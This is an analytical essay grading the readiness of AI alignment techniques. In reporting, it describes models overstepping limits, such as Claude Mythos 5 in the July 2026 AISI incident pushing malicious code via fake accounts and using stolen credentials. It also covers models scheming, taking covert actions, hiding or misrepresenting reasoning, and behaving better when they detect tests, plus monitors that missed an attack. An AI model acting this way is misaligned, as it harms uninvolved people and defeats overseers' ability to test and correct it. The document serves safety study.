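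The conditions can greatly lower a system's readiness level. Vasquez and colleagues report that some systems at level 9 on the ordinary scale dropped to level 1 in case studies of a related framework with the same five conditions.

Browne and Bailey suggest that a system could pass the alignment condition if extensive testing finds no violations of certain constraints, though they accept that complete assurance is probably impossible. They cover only narrow systems that work under human supervision, such as those for target recognition, and leave out artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's).

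Their alignment condition applies to a finished system, so it doesn't show how mature the underlying technique is. A drone might respect every no-strike zone in testing because its developers have a reliable method, or because the tests were easy. A sponsor planning the next, more capable drone would need to know which explanation is correct.

### What exists for alignment

*AGI Safety*, a section of the online textbook AI Safety Atlas, briefly applies NASA's scale directly to alignment. In a list of what a solution to alignment would need, it warns that most of the solutions it discusses have "very low Technology Readiness Levels", and a footnote explains the scale. The section doesn't assign a level to any technique or give evidence for one, so the remark is an informed opinion rather than an assessment.

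Evan Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) covers one area in much more detail. It divides interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, into eight problems that build on each other. The problems differ in how much of a model researchers can understand and in what they can do with that understanding.

| What researchers understand | In a finished model | As it develops in training | Even after training against their tools |
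|---|---|---|---|
| Individual parts | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The whole of a model that isn't deceptive | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| The whole of a deceptive model | About as hard as 7 | 7 | 8 |

Hubinger calls a model deceptive if it understands its training and behaves well in order to get through it. The last column covers a different danger. Suppose a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, and developers train the model until the tool no longer shows this. The model may have stopped caring about coins, or it may still care about them in a way the tool can't detect. A tool solves the problems in that column only if developers can still rely on it after such training.

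In 2022 Hubinger saw real progress on problem 1, some on problem 2, essentially none on problem 3 and a little on problem 4. He thought alignment would be within reach once researchers solved problem 6, though developers would still have to know that their model wasn't deceptive. He suggested that they might use the tools to rule out something deception requires, such as planning far ahead.

Hubinger's numbers show the order of the problems, so they are not readiness levels. Each problem could have its own readiness level from 1 to 9. For example, a tool for examining a model's individual parts could be in daily use while nobody had tried to train the deception out of a deceptive model.

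Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) grades the difficulty of the whole alignment problem by what would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI that could profoundly change society.

| Difficulty | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, without harmful goals |
| 2 | Training on human feedback |
| 3 | Adding feedback from AI systems |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, or helping people supervise systems more capable than they are |
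| 5 | Better oversight methods that AI researchers help to develop |
| 6 | Oversight that uses advanced interpretability |
| 7 | Experiments on contained but potentially catastrophic systems |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI systems generalize |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the basis of current AI |
| 10 | Nothing; the problem is impossible |

Nobody knows which row matches the actual difficulty of alignment. Martin placed the techniques that companies were using in 2023 between 2 and 3, with substantial research on 4 to 6. These numbers measure the difficulty of the problem rather than the readiness of the techniques, and more mature techniques tend to have lower numbers. Training on human feedback, the most mature technique in the table, is at 2 because it would be enough only if the problem is easy.

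Martin's scale has more in common with Bilbro's advancement degree of difficulty, which estimates how hard the remaining work is. Bilbro's assessors can compare a job with similar past jobs, but nobody has ever aligned a system much more capable than people. Martin expected the required level to rise as models improved. He thought GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, might need only level 2 or 3, and its successor level 5.

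Vasquez and colleagues' 2026 survey covers more than half a dozen readiness scales for AI, including ones for medicine, government and business, but none for alignment techniques.

### An illustrative scale for alignment techniques

The table below, adapted from NASA's definitions, illustrates what such a scale could look like. No company or agency uses it, and nobody has tested whether assessors would agree on the grades.

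Before grading an alignment technique, an assessor has to name the failure it should prevent or detect and the kind of AI system it is for. The grade also needs a date, as Héder recommended for information technology in general.

| Level | Evidence for the technique |
|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed or proved something about AI systems that a technique could use |
| 2 | Someone has described a technique and how it would prevent or detect the failure |
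| 3 | The central idea works on small models or artificial tasks |
| 4 | The technique works on a full-sized model in the laboratory, on failures that researchers planted or already knew about |
| 5 | It works on a model as capable as the intended one, in the conditions most likely to break it, and the results match its developers' predictions |
| 6 | The complete procedure, including the people who carry it out, works in those conditions while independent testers try to defeat it |
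| 7 | The procedure works on the intended system in a limited release |
| 8 | The final procedure has passed every test required for general release |
| 9 | The procedure has a record of success in general use, with monitoring that would show if it stopped working |

The conditions most likely to make a technique fail include hostile users, tasks whose results people can't check, and a model that recognizes when it is being tested.

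Three rules from the product scales suit alignment techniques. Assessors grade the claim developers make, however broad it is. When the evidence is unclear, they choose the lower level. If a company replaces its model with a similar one, the technique returns to level 7 for new tests. A much more capable model counts as a different kind of system, so the technique needs a new grade.

Level 5 requires testing the technique on a model as capable as the intended one. If nobody has built such a model, the technique can't get past level 4, however good the research is, unless someone shows that tests on weaker models are an adequate substitute.

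### Two grades for the same technique

The grades below are rough, and another assessor could easily put most of them a level or two higher or lower. "Today's products" means commercial AI models doing ordinary tasks whose results people can mostly check. "Far more capable systems" means systems whose work even experts can't check without help.

| Technique | Today's products | Far more capable systems |
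|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | 9 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 5 | 2 |
| Scalable oversight | 5 | 3 |
| ARC's theoretical program | 2 | 2 |

In training on human preferences, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Martin notes that companies were already using this method widely in 2023. It makes chatbots much better at following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Its record is long enough for level 9 for that limited purpose, provided the company monitors the results.

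*AGI Safety* still calls the technique fragile, and cites an experiment in which researchers trained models to misbehave when they saw a particular cue. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behavior. With a far more capable system, people would also be rating work they didn't understand, and the model could learn to produce whatever looks good to them. The idea of using human ratings for such a system is clear enough for level 2, but nobody has shown that it works when the raters can't tell good work from bad.

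A readiness level measures what people have demonstrated, so a technique with a low level may still work. If Martin's difficulty level 2 turns out to be right, training on human feedback will be enough to align even very powerful systems, but its readiness level would still be low today.

The grade for interpretability depends heavily on what developers want to learn. They can already use interpretability tools on real language models to find some of the causes of a model's behavior. A 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog proposes using interpretability, alongside other methods, to audit new models during development. Level 5 is a fair grade for this use, and a company that relied on the tools in its release decisions could argue for level 7.

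Developers would need to solve at least Hubinger's problem 6, and probably 7, to show that a far more capable model has no harmful aim anywhere inside it. Finding one suspicious part is much easier than proving there are none, so success at the first is weak evidence of readiness for the second, which seems to be at level 2.

One approach to scalable oversight is to have AI systems point out errors in each other's work, so that a person judges only the disputed points. Another is to break a hard task into pieces that people can check. The Anthropic post includes "present-day forms of scalable oversight" in its plan for training models, which supports a grade of about 5 for current products.

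Researchers can also imitate the future problem of supervising far more capable systems by asking people to supervise a model on a subject they don't know, then comparing their judgments with an expert's. Experiments like this support rating the technique at level 3 for use on such systems, one level above the other techniques. They show that the central idea can work when the supervisor is weaker than the model, but not that it will work when the gap is much larger and no expert knows the right answer.

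*ARC's theoretical program.* The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that looks for methods with a mathematical basis. One problem it studies is how to get a model to report what it knows. In ARC's example, an AI system guards a diamond that people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the picture still looks fine. The system may know that the diamond is gone, but training it on people's judgments could teach it to report what the camera shows. ARC also wants to estimate how a network will behave by reasoning about its internal structure, using arguments less strict than a proof.

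ARC wants methods that keep working no matter how capable a model becomes, so its program gets the same grade in both columns. Its problems and some possible approaches are well defined, which fits level 2. A sponsor who funded techniques by grade would put ARC last. But if alignment is as hard as level 8 on Martin's scale, only theoretical work like ARC's would be enough.

The Anthropic post combines the first three techniques, which could be more reliable than any one alone. Suppose training leaves a serious flaw in 20 percent of models, and an audit misses 20 percent of serious flaws. If the failures are independent, 4 percent of models end up with an undetected flaw. That figure rises to 20 percent if the flaws that training leaves are exactly the ones audits can't detect. The Manhattan Project's parallel routes helped because they had different weaknesses, and a sponsor would need evidence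 that these techniques do too.

### The dispute over single neurons

Readiness scales treat the basic principles at level 1 as settled. Interpretability researchers still disagree about one of the most basic principles in their field: whether the parts of a neural network can be understood individually.

A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons, each of which responds strongly to some inputs and weakly to others. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers wrote that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. In one vision model, a single neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

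The usual explanation is superposition. If a network has to represent many more concepts than it has neurons, the concepts have to share neurons. Many researchers therefore stopped studying single neurons and trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the shared signals into clearer "features".

Some recent evidence supports that choice. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares 100 random neurons with 100 random features from a vision model. An automated judge rated how clearly the images representing each one showed a single concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The neurons averaged 2.24, and the features did substantially better. This was a small pilot, and the result may not carry over to language models.

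However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can explain a piece of a language model's behavior with about as few neurons as autoencoder features.

Researchers also disagree about why some neurons respond to several things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an explanation that doesn't involve crowding. For example, a network with two neurons might represent just two concepts, "cat" as the pair of signals (0.7, 0.7) and "car" as (0.7, −0.7). The network has enough room to give each concept its own direction, but the first neuron responds equally to cats and cars. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, cautions that mixed neurons don't prove superposition, and that autoencoders can find understandable features even where there is no superposition.

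If the result from Arora and colleagues holds widely, researchers can study neurons directly and may not need to train a second network first. Interpretability might then advance faster than its current grade suggests.

But the dispute also shows why the two grades for interpretability are so far apart. A tool can help auditors find problems in today's models even if its developers are wrong about why it works, because the auditors can check its findings against the model's behavior. With a far more capable model, they would have to rely much more on theory to know whether the tool still worked. For a similar reason, NASA requires performance to match predictions at level 4 and above. Interpretability researchers can't make such predictions with much confidence while they disagree about what the basic parts of a network are.

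## Testing alignment techniques for systems that do not yet exist

On the illustrative scale, an alignment technique for far more capable systems stays at level 4 until someone builds such a system to test it on. Developers will need a working technique when that system arrives, so they cannot wait until then to start testing. Researchers can test on the best model they have, but those tests have problems that engineers rarely face when testing a mirror or a rocket.

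### Grades that expire

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tracks the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10) and roughly triple in six months, the longest that GAO's experts let a readiness grade stand. A company that spent a year thoroughly testing a technique could finish with excellent results for a model no longer in use.

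The doubling rate seems fairly solid as a description of METR's tasks. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as known exactly, although that figure often comes from only a few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for that uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The time horizons were much less certain, since one plausible kind of error would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time matters more for deciding how often to repeat a test.

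It is more doubtful whether METR's tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an extrapolation of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI's staff use its models. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave a task length of 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate. This was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, which was therefore about 12 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

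If Naam is right, grades stay valid longer than METR's figure suggests. But an assessor mainly needs to know whether a new model has gained an ability that makes the technique fail, and task length is only a rough measure of that. For example, a model could get slightly better at software and much better at noticing when someone is testing it.

### Models that notice the test

An AI model may behave better if it recognizes that it is being tested, unlike a mirror, which doesn't bend less because it is in a test chamber. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness."

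OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried to train models not to scheme, meaning not to secretly pursue goals of their own. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) describes the work. Because a scheming model would hide its goals, the researchers measured covert actions instead, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against scheming before it acted, then tested it on 26 evaluations that differed from its training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

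But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. When the researchers varied this awareness, the model took fewer covert actions the more aware it was. They therefore couldn't rule out that awareness caused part of the improvement.

The more tests a model recognizes, the more its measured rate of misbehavior could understate the rate in actual use. Suppose a trained model recognizes 90 percent of its tests and never misbehaves in them. A measured rate of 0.4 percent would then mean a rate of 4 percent in the tests it mistook for real work. In actual use, where it would encounter few tests, the rate could also be close to 4 percent, ten times the measured rate.

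### The July 2026 incident

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what attackers could do with advanced AI models. It used to run these tests with open internet access and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. In July 2026, it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

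In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model's reasoning described the maintainer as simulated, so it may have sincerely believed that it wasn't attacking a real person.

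Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. With all 16 added, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

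Yet when the researchers stopped and asked the model directly, about four additions were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. An assessor who relied on direct questions would have rated this model well.

It also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It often pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of invalid reason in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favored finishing the task, but they could not check this without access to the training data.

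They then ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
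| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The last three models, which Anthropic released after Mythos 5, look far safer, but Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether Anthropic had made its models better behaved or just better at spotting an alignment test. The possibility of such a test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2 percent of runs, and much more often in the newer models' reasoning.

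XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. There is some evidence for better training. In a review of four similar incidents, Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Both explanations could be partly true. The way to separate them is probably OpenAI and Apollo's method of changing the model's awareness directly and seeing how much its behavior changes.

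Awareness of being in a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model might do things there that it wouldn't do in the real world. In 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. But Mythos 5 called a real person simulated and attacked them, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model calls the setting a simulation in its reasoning.

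Researchers can make tests harder for models to recognize. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) produced test runs that models couldn't reliably distinguish from records of real use. But Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the July incident because it recognized the simulation too often. The same test had worked on the other models, so test environments, like readiness grades, can go out of date.

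### Realistic tests can do harm

The simplest way to make a test look real is to use the real internet, but the July incident showed that this is dangerous. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

The four incidents that Anthropic reviewed were accidents. Claude models were doing security exercises with instructions that said they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In October 2026 Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

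That decision was sensible, but it also removed the most realistic tests Anthropic had. If the Mars landing system had failed on its test rocket, the team would have lost a rocket, whereas a capable model that fails a test on the open internet can harm people who never agreed to take part. Developers can avoid that risk by using a simulation, but the model may recognize that it is in one.

At level 7, testing a system differs very little from releasing it. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, a 24-hour alignment review before wider use inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behavior appeared only afterward, during monitored internal use. Long tasks on a network are hard to test in a day. The institute concludes that developers should rely less on pre-release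 tests and more on staged releases and close monitoring.

With a much more capable system, developers might miss the first failure or be unable to recover from it. When Anthropic replayed its incidents, the monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. The monitors that review a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to treat the setting as simulated.

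### Planting the flaw

Researchers can't test on the future system, so they test on something similar. One substitute is a model they deliberately train to misbehave. They know what is wrong with it, so they can check whether a technique finds or removes the flaw.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to investigate. Three teams found it. In the OpenAI and Apollo study, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and then applied the anti-scheming training. The training largely stopped the model from pursuing the goal, but the researchers could still provoke misbehavior when they tried harder.

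Results like these fit level 4 on the illustrative scale, but planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. The biased reasoning in Mythos 5, for example, was not planted. Anthropic's audits before release did not show how severe it was, and when the company later searched its training data and earlier models, it couldn't find a single root cause. A technique that catches every planted flaw might still miss one like this.

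### Supervisors who know less than the model

Another substitute is an experiment in scalable oversight, in which people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about a story they weren't allowed to read. Two AI debaters that had the text argued for different answers. People who followed the debates were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people without help.

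The debates clearly helped, but the judges' only disadvantage was not having a text that anyone could have given them. With a far more capable model, people might not understand the answer even if they had all the evidence.

The experiment would be much more useful as part of a series. If researchers widened the gap in steps and accuracy fell slowly, they would have some basis for guessing how the method performs at the next step, which a single result at one gap does not provide.

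### Safety cases

A developer who can't run the right test can still explain why the system should be safe and let others look for flaws in the reasoning. One way to do this is with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include it in their safety policies.

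*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes two kinds of safety case, or argument that a system is safe, for misuse. In the first, the developer uses test results to argue that the model isn't capable of causing the harm. In the second, the model is capable, but testers with extra advantages have tried to get past its safeguards, and the developer uses their results to argue that the remaining risk is low enough. The first kind is easier to make, but it can stop holding as soon as the model becomes more capable.

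A well-made safety case has a clear advantage over a readiness level because a reader can find the exact step that depends on a test nobody could run. A rating of level 4 doesn't show whether a technique needs one more test or ten.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), argues that most safety cases for advanced AI aren't well made. Its main criticism is about timing. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when development starts, begin by listing what could go wrong, and keep revising it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written safety cases about the moment of release, arguing in effect that the developer looked for problems and found none.

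Some researchers compare AI safety with aircraft safety. A plane is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. The researchers also found a published AI safety case that offers evidence for a claim about cyberattacks but no argument linking the two. Safety cases like this can become "paper safety", which approves a decision someone has already made.

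Feakins and colleagues add that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing how well they have worked in industries such as nuclear power. That record doesn't support AI safety cases if the researchers leave out the methods that produced it. Héder made much the same point about the spread of readiness levels beyond NASA.

The criticism is persuasive, but following the advice would be harder for AI than for aircraft. An engine designer can calculate how a thicker blade changes the chance of a fracture. AI developers usually can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behavior in an unfamiliar situation, and Anthropic couldn't fully explain a flaw even after it had appeared. The early chapters of a safety case for a future model would therefore contain many guesses. Writing them down early would still help, because researchers would learn which tests they need while there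 is time to develop them.

### Do results carry over to stronger models?

All these substitutes depend on one assumption, which is that what researchers learn from a weaker model stays true of a stronger one.

Shah and colleagues give the main argument for testing alignment techniques on current models. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's general abilities won't jump if developers increase computing power and research effort gradually. If that holds, developers can test a technique on each new model, find any assumptions that no longer hold, and fix them before the next model. The technique only has to work for the next few steps in capability, not for an arbitrarily capable system. But approximate continuity doesn't limit how quickly those steps come, so developers might have very little time between them if AI speeds up AI research.

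They also concede that a single leap from today's chatbots to a system that could do all human work would very likely bring some major problem they hadn't foreseen. They think AI progress hasn't come in such leaps so far.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, expects something closer to the leap. He thinks a sufficiently capable system will suddenly understand its situation much better and be able to consider far more plans, including ways around every technique that worked before. Experiments on weaker models would then falsely reassure developers. This corresponds to level 8 and above on Martin's difficulty scale, where developers need a theory in advance because they can't safely learn by trial and error.

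Nobody has built a system that could settle the argument, but the AISI results bear on a smaller version of it. They suggest that behavior can change abruptly even if capability grows smoothly. The share of runs with an attack rose from 8 percent for Opus 4.8 to 60 percent for Mythos 5, then fell to 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. Using one model's rate to predict the next model's would have been badly wrong both times.

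GPT-5.5 scored zero, but when it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning. An assessor who read the reasoning as well as the score could have seen that the zero was fragile, because a more capable model might get past those obstacles. OpenAI's next two models in the table did attack.

The kinds of failure seem to carry over from one model to the next better than the rates do. Six of the eight models attempted the attack at least once. Anthropic's review describes the incidents as more severe cases of biased reasoning and recklessness, both of which it had seen in milder forms in earlier models. Tests on present models are therefore a good way to learn which failures to look for in the next one, but they predict the rates poorly. They would also miss failures that appear only in much more capable systems, which are the kind Soares is worried about.

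### Why the satellite exception doesn't fit

GAO counts satellites as mature at level 6, and a developer of alignment techniques could ask for the same allowance. But satellite engineers know which conditions in space they have to reproduce on the ground. Anthropic had never tested a model in a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits, and those conditions turned out to be the ones that mattered. Satellite engineers can also test the actual part that will fly, while alignment researchers have to test a weaker model in place of the one they are worried about.

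NASA accepts stand-ins when engineers understand how to scale up the result, as with the small mirrors that represented the petals of a large telescope. Alignment researchers would need similar grounds for testing on a weaker model in place of a stronger one, and they could start building them now. Before a company finishes a new model, researchers could record how often they expect a technique to fail on it, then run the test once the model is ready. If their predictions held for several models in a row, including some large jumps in capability, tests on weaker models would begin to count as a fair substitute.

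They would have to check for evaluation awareness each time. Otherwise a prediction of good behavior could come true just because the model had recognized the test.

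## Setting a date for alignment work

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started a program called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Superalignment is the clearest attempt so far at a crash program for alignment, but OpenAI closed it after ten months.

### Superalignment

OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it had no way to steer or control a superintelligent system. Its existing techniques depended on people supervising the AI, and people wouldn't be able to supervise something much smarter than they were. It also thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade.

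The plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use huge amounts of computing power to multiply its work. Before trusting this system, the team would have to train it on tasks that people can't easily judge, using other AI systems to help with the judging. The team would also search automatically for bad behavior and for suspicious patterns inside the model, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its techniques caught them.

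Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years. Leike called this the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than humanity had spent on the subject in total, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). But the promise did not include a share of any computing power the company secured later. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20 percent of its current total will equal 2.5 percent of its total three years later.

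The team's best-known result, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, came out in December 2023. The researchers used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label examples, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, including the incorrect ones. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, which was well above the weaker model but below what GPT-4 could do with correct labels. The method worked less well for learning which chatbot answers people prefer.

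In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products.

An assessor in July 2023 could have graded the plan roughly like this, using the illustrative scale for alignment techniques:

| Necessary part | What existed in July 2023 | Level for superintelligence |
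|---|---|---|
| AI help with judging hard tasks | Early experiments | 3 |
| Control over how training carries over to tasks nobody can judge | A research aim | 2 |
| Automated search for bad behavior and suspicious internals | Early experiments | 3 |
| Tests of the whole process on deliberately misaligned models | A proposal | 2 |
| An automated alignment researcher | A concept | 2 |

The whole plan was at readiness level 2 because its least mature parts were. Its difficulty would have been at least 8 on Bilbro's nine-step scale, since nobody had done anything similar except in the broadest sense. At that level, the record of space and weapon programs gives no reliable way to estimate a finishing date.

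The assessor would also have noticed that the team might not be able to reach level 5 by its July 2027 deadline, because that level requires a test on a model as capable as the intended one. If superintelligence hadn't arrived by then, the team would have had no such model to use, and if it had arrived much earlier, the techniques would have been late. So the team could meet its deadline only by persuading people without the most direct evidence. OpenAI seems to have seen this, because its definition of success included evidence and arguments that would convince machine learning and safety researchers.

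A low grade wouldn't have predicted how the program ended, though. The team lost its leaders and, by Leike's account, had trouble getting resources, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the research could have worked. A sponsor can learn more from how OpenAI planned for failure. The company said only that it hoped its findings would help everyone "plan appropriately", and it didn't commit to holding back a model if the techniques weren't ready.

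### Who sets the deadline

OpenAI chose the four-year deadline, but a later date wouldn't have given the researchers more time. They need working techniques before the systems that require them arrive, so the time they have depends largely on how fast AI capabilities grow. On METR's software tasks, the length of task a model can complete is doubling every few months.

The deadline is also imposed on each company, to a lesser degree. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they can't safely slow the race on their own and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain everyone. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's current chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He published this three days after OpenAI released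 GPT-6 Astra (The Next Web, *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). The deadline is at least partly a choice for the leading companies and their governments as a group, because they could move it if they all acted together.

Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI think the deadline has already passed for their strongest models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that these models were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees were also debating whether to keep future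 models for internal use only.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of one recent model to do more work on security.

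The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell what share of employees "many" refers to. But part of their account matches what Pachocki had written under his own name. The sources said some models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it, and Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning.

People who accept that the techniques are immature still disagree about what to do. Some want a crash program, some want basic research first, some want to hold back stronger models, and some distrust the measurements altogether. Many hold more than one of these positions.

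### Start a crash program now

Sutskever and Leike argued in 2023 that alignment was a tractable machine learning problem. They said that many ideas had done well in preliminary experiments, measures of progress were improving, and researchers could study much of the problem on existing models. In their view, the field lacked a concentrated effort by excellent people.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the case for automating alignment research in a more recent essay. He argues that human researchers are slow and scarce, and that if AI speeds up the work of making models more capable while safety still depends on people, they will probably run out of time. He therefore wants to try "extremely hard" to build AI systems that can safely do alignment research at the level of the best human experts.

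He thinks an aligned system at the level of human experts is a better target than an aligned superintelligence. It is no harder to build, so anyone who could build the superintelligence could build the expert-level system first and then use its help. People might also manage to build the expert-level system even if they could never have aligned a superintelligence directly.

OpenAI still follows a version of this plan. Pachocki says part of the company's first priority is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment.

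Neither Carlsmith nor Pachocki gives a date for solving alignment, which is wise at this level of readiness. A crash program would still need several routes with different weaknesses, as the Manhattan Project had. If every route depends on the same automated researcher, extra money will buy more work but little protection if that researcher is unreliable.

### Fund basic research first

ARC's search for alignment methods that work no matter how capable a model becomes is the clearest example of putting theory first. The argument for it resembles the one critics made against Nixon's cancer program, that nobody could plan a cure without knowing how cancer starts.

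Pachocki agrees that researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalization, which would tell them how a model will act in situations unlike its training. He writes that AI is "grown more than designed", and that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. He thinks researchers probably can't develop such a theory soon without help from more powerful AI. For now, he considers ways of checking alignment techniques arguably even more important than the techniques themselves.

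The two sides mostly disagree about time. Waiting for a theory would make sense if the deadline could move by decades, but if powerful systems are only a few years away, a program that waits may have nothing to offer when they arrive. Pachocki adds that alignment has usually advanced together with AI in general. For example, reading a model's reasoning became possible only after developers had built models that reason in writing.

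That is a good argument for funding other work alongside theory, not in place of it. Theoretical work needs much less computing power than training a leading model, so a sponsor can usually afford both.

### Hold back stronger models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued that companies must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he repeated that he opposed a complete pause. He thinks a pause is infeasible, would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and would deprive people of AI's benefits. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

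He proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits that prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and limits on the pace of the most advanced models. Some of the people who spoke to Mills would go further and stop training now.

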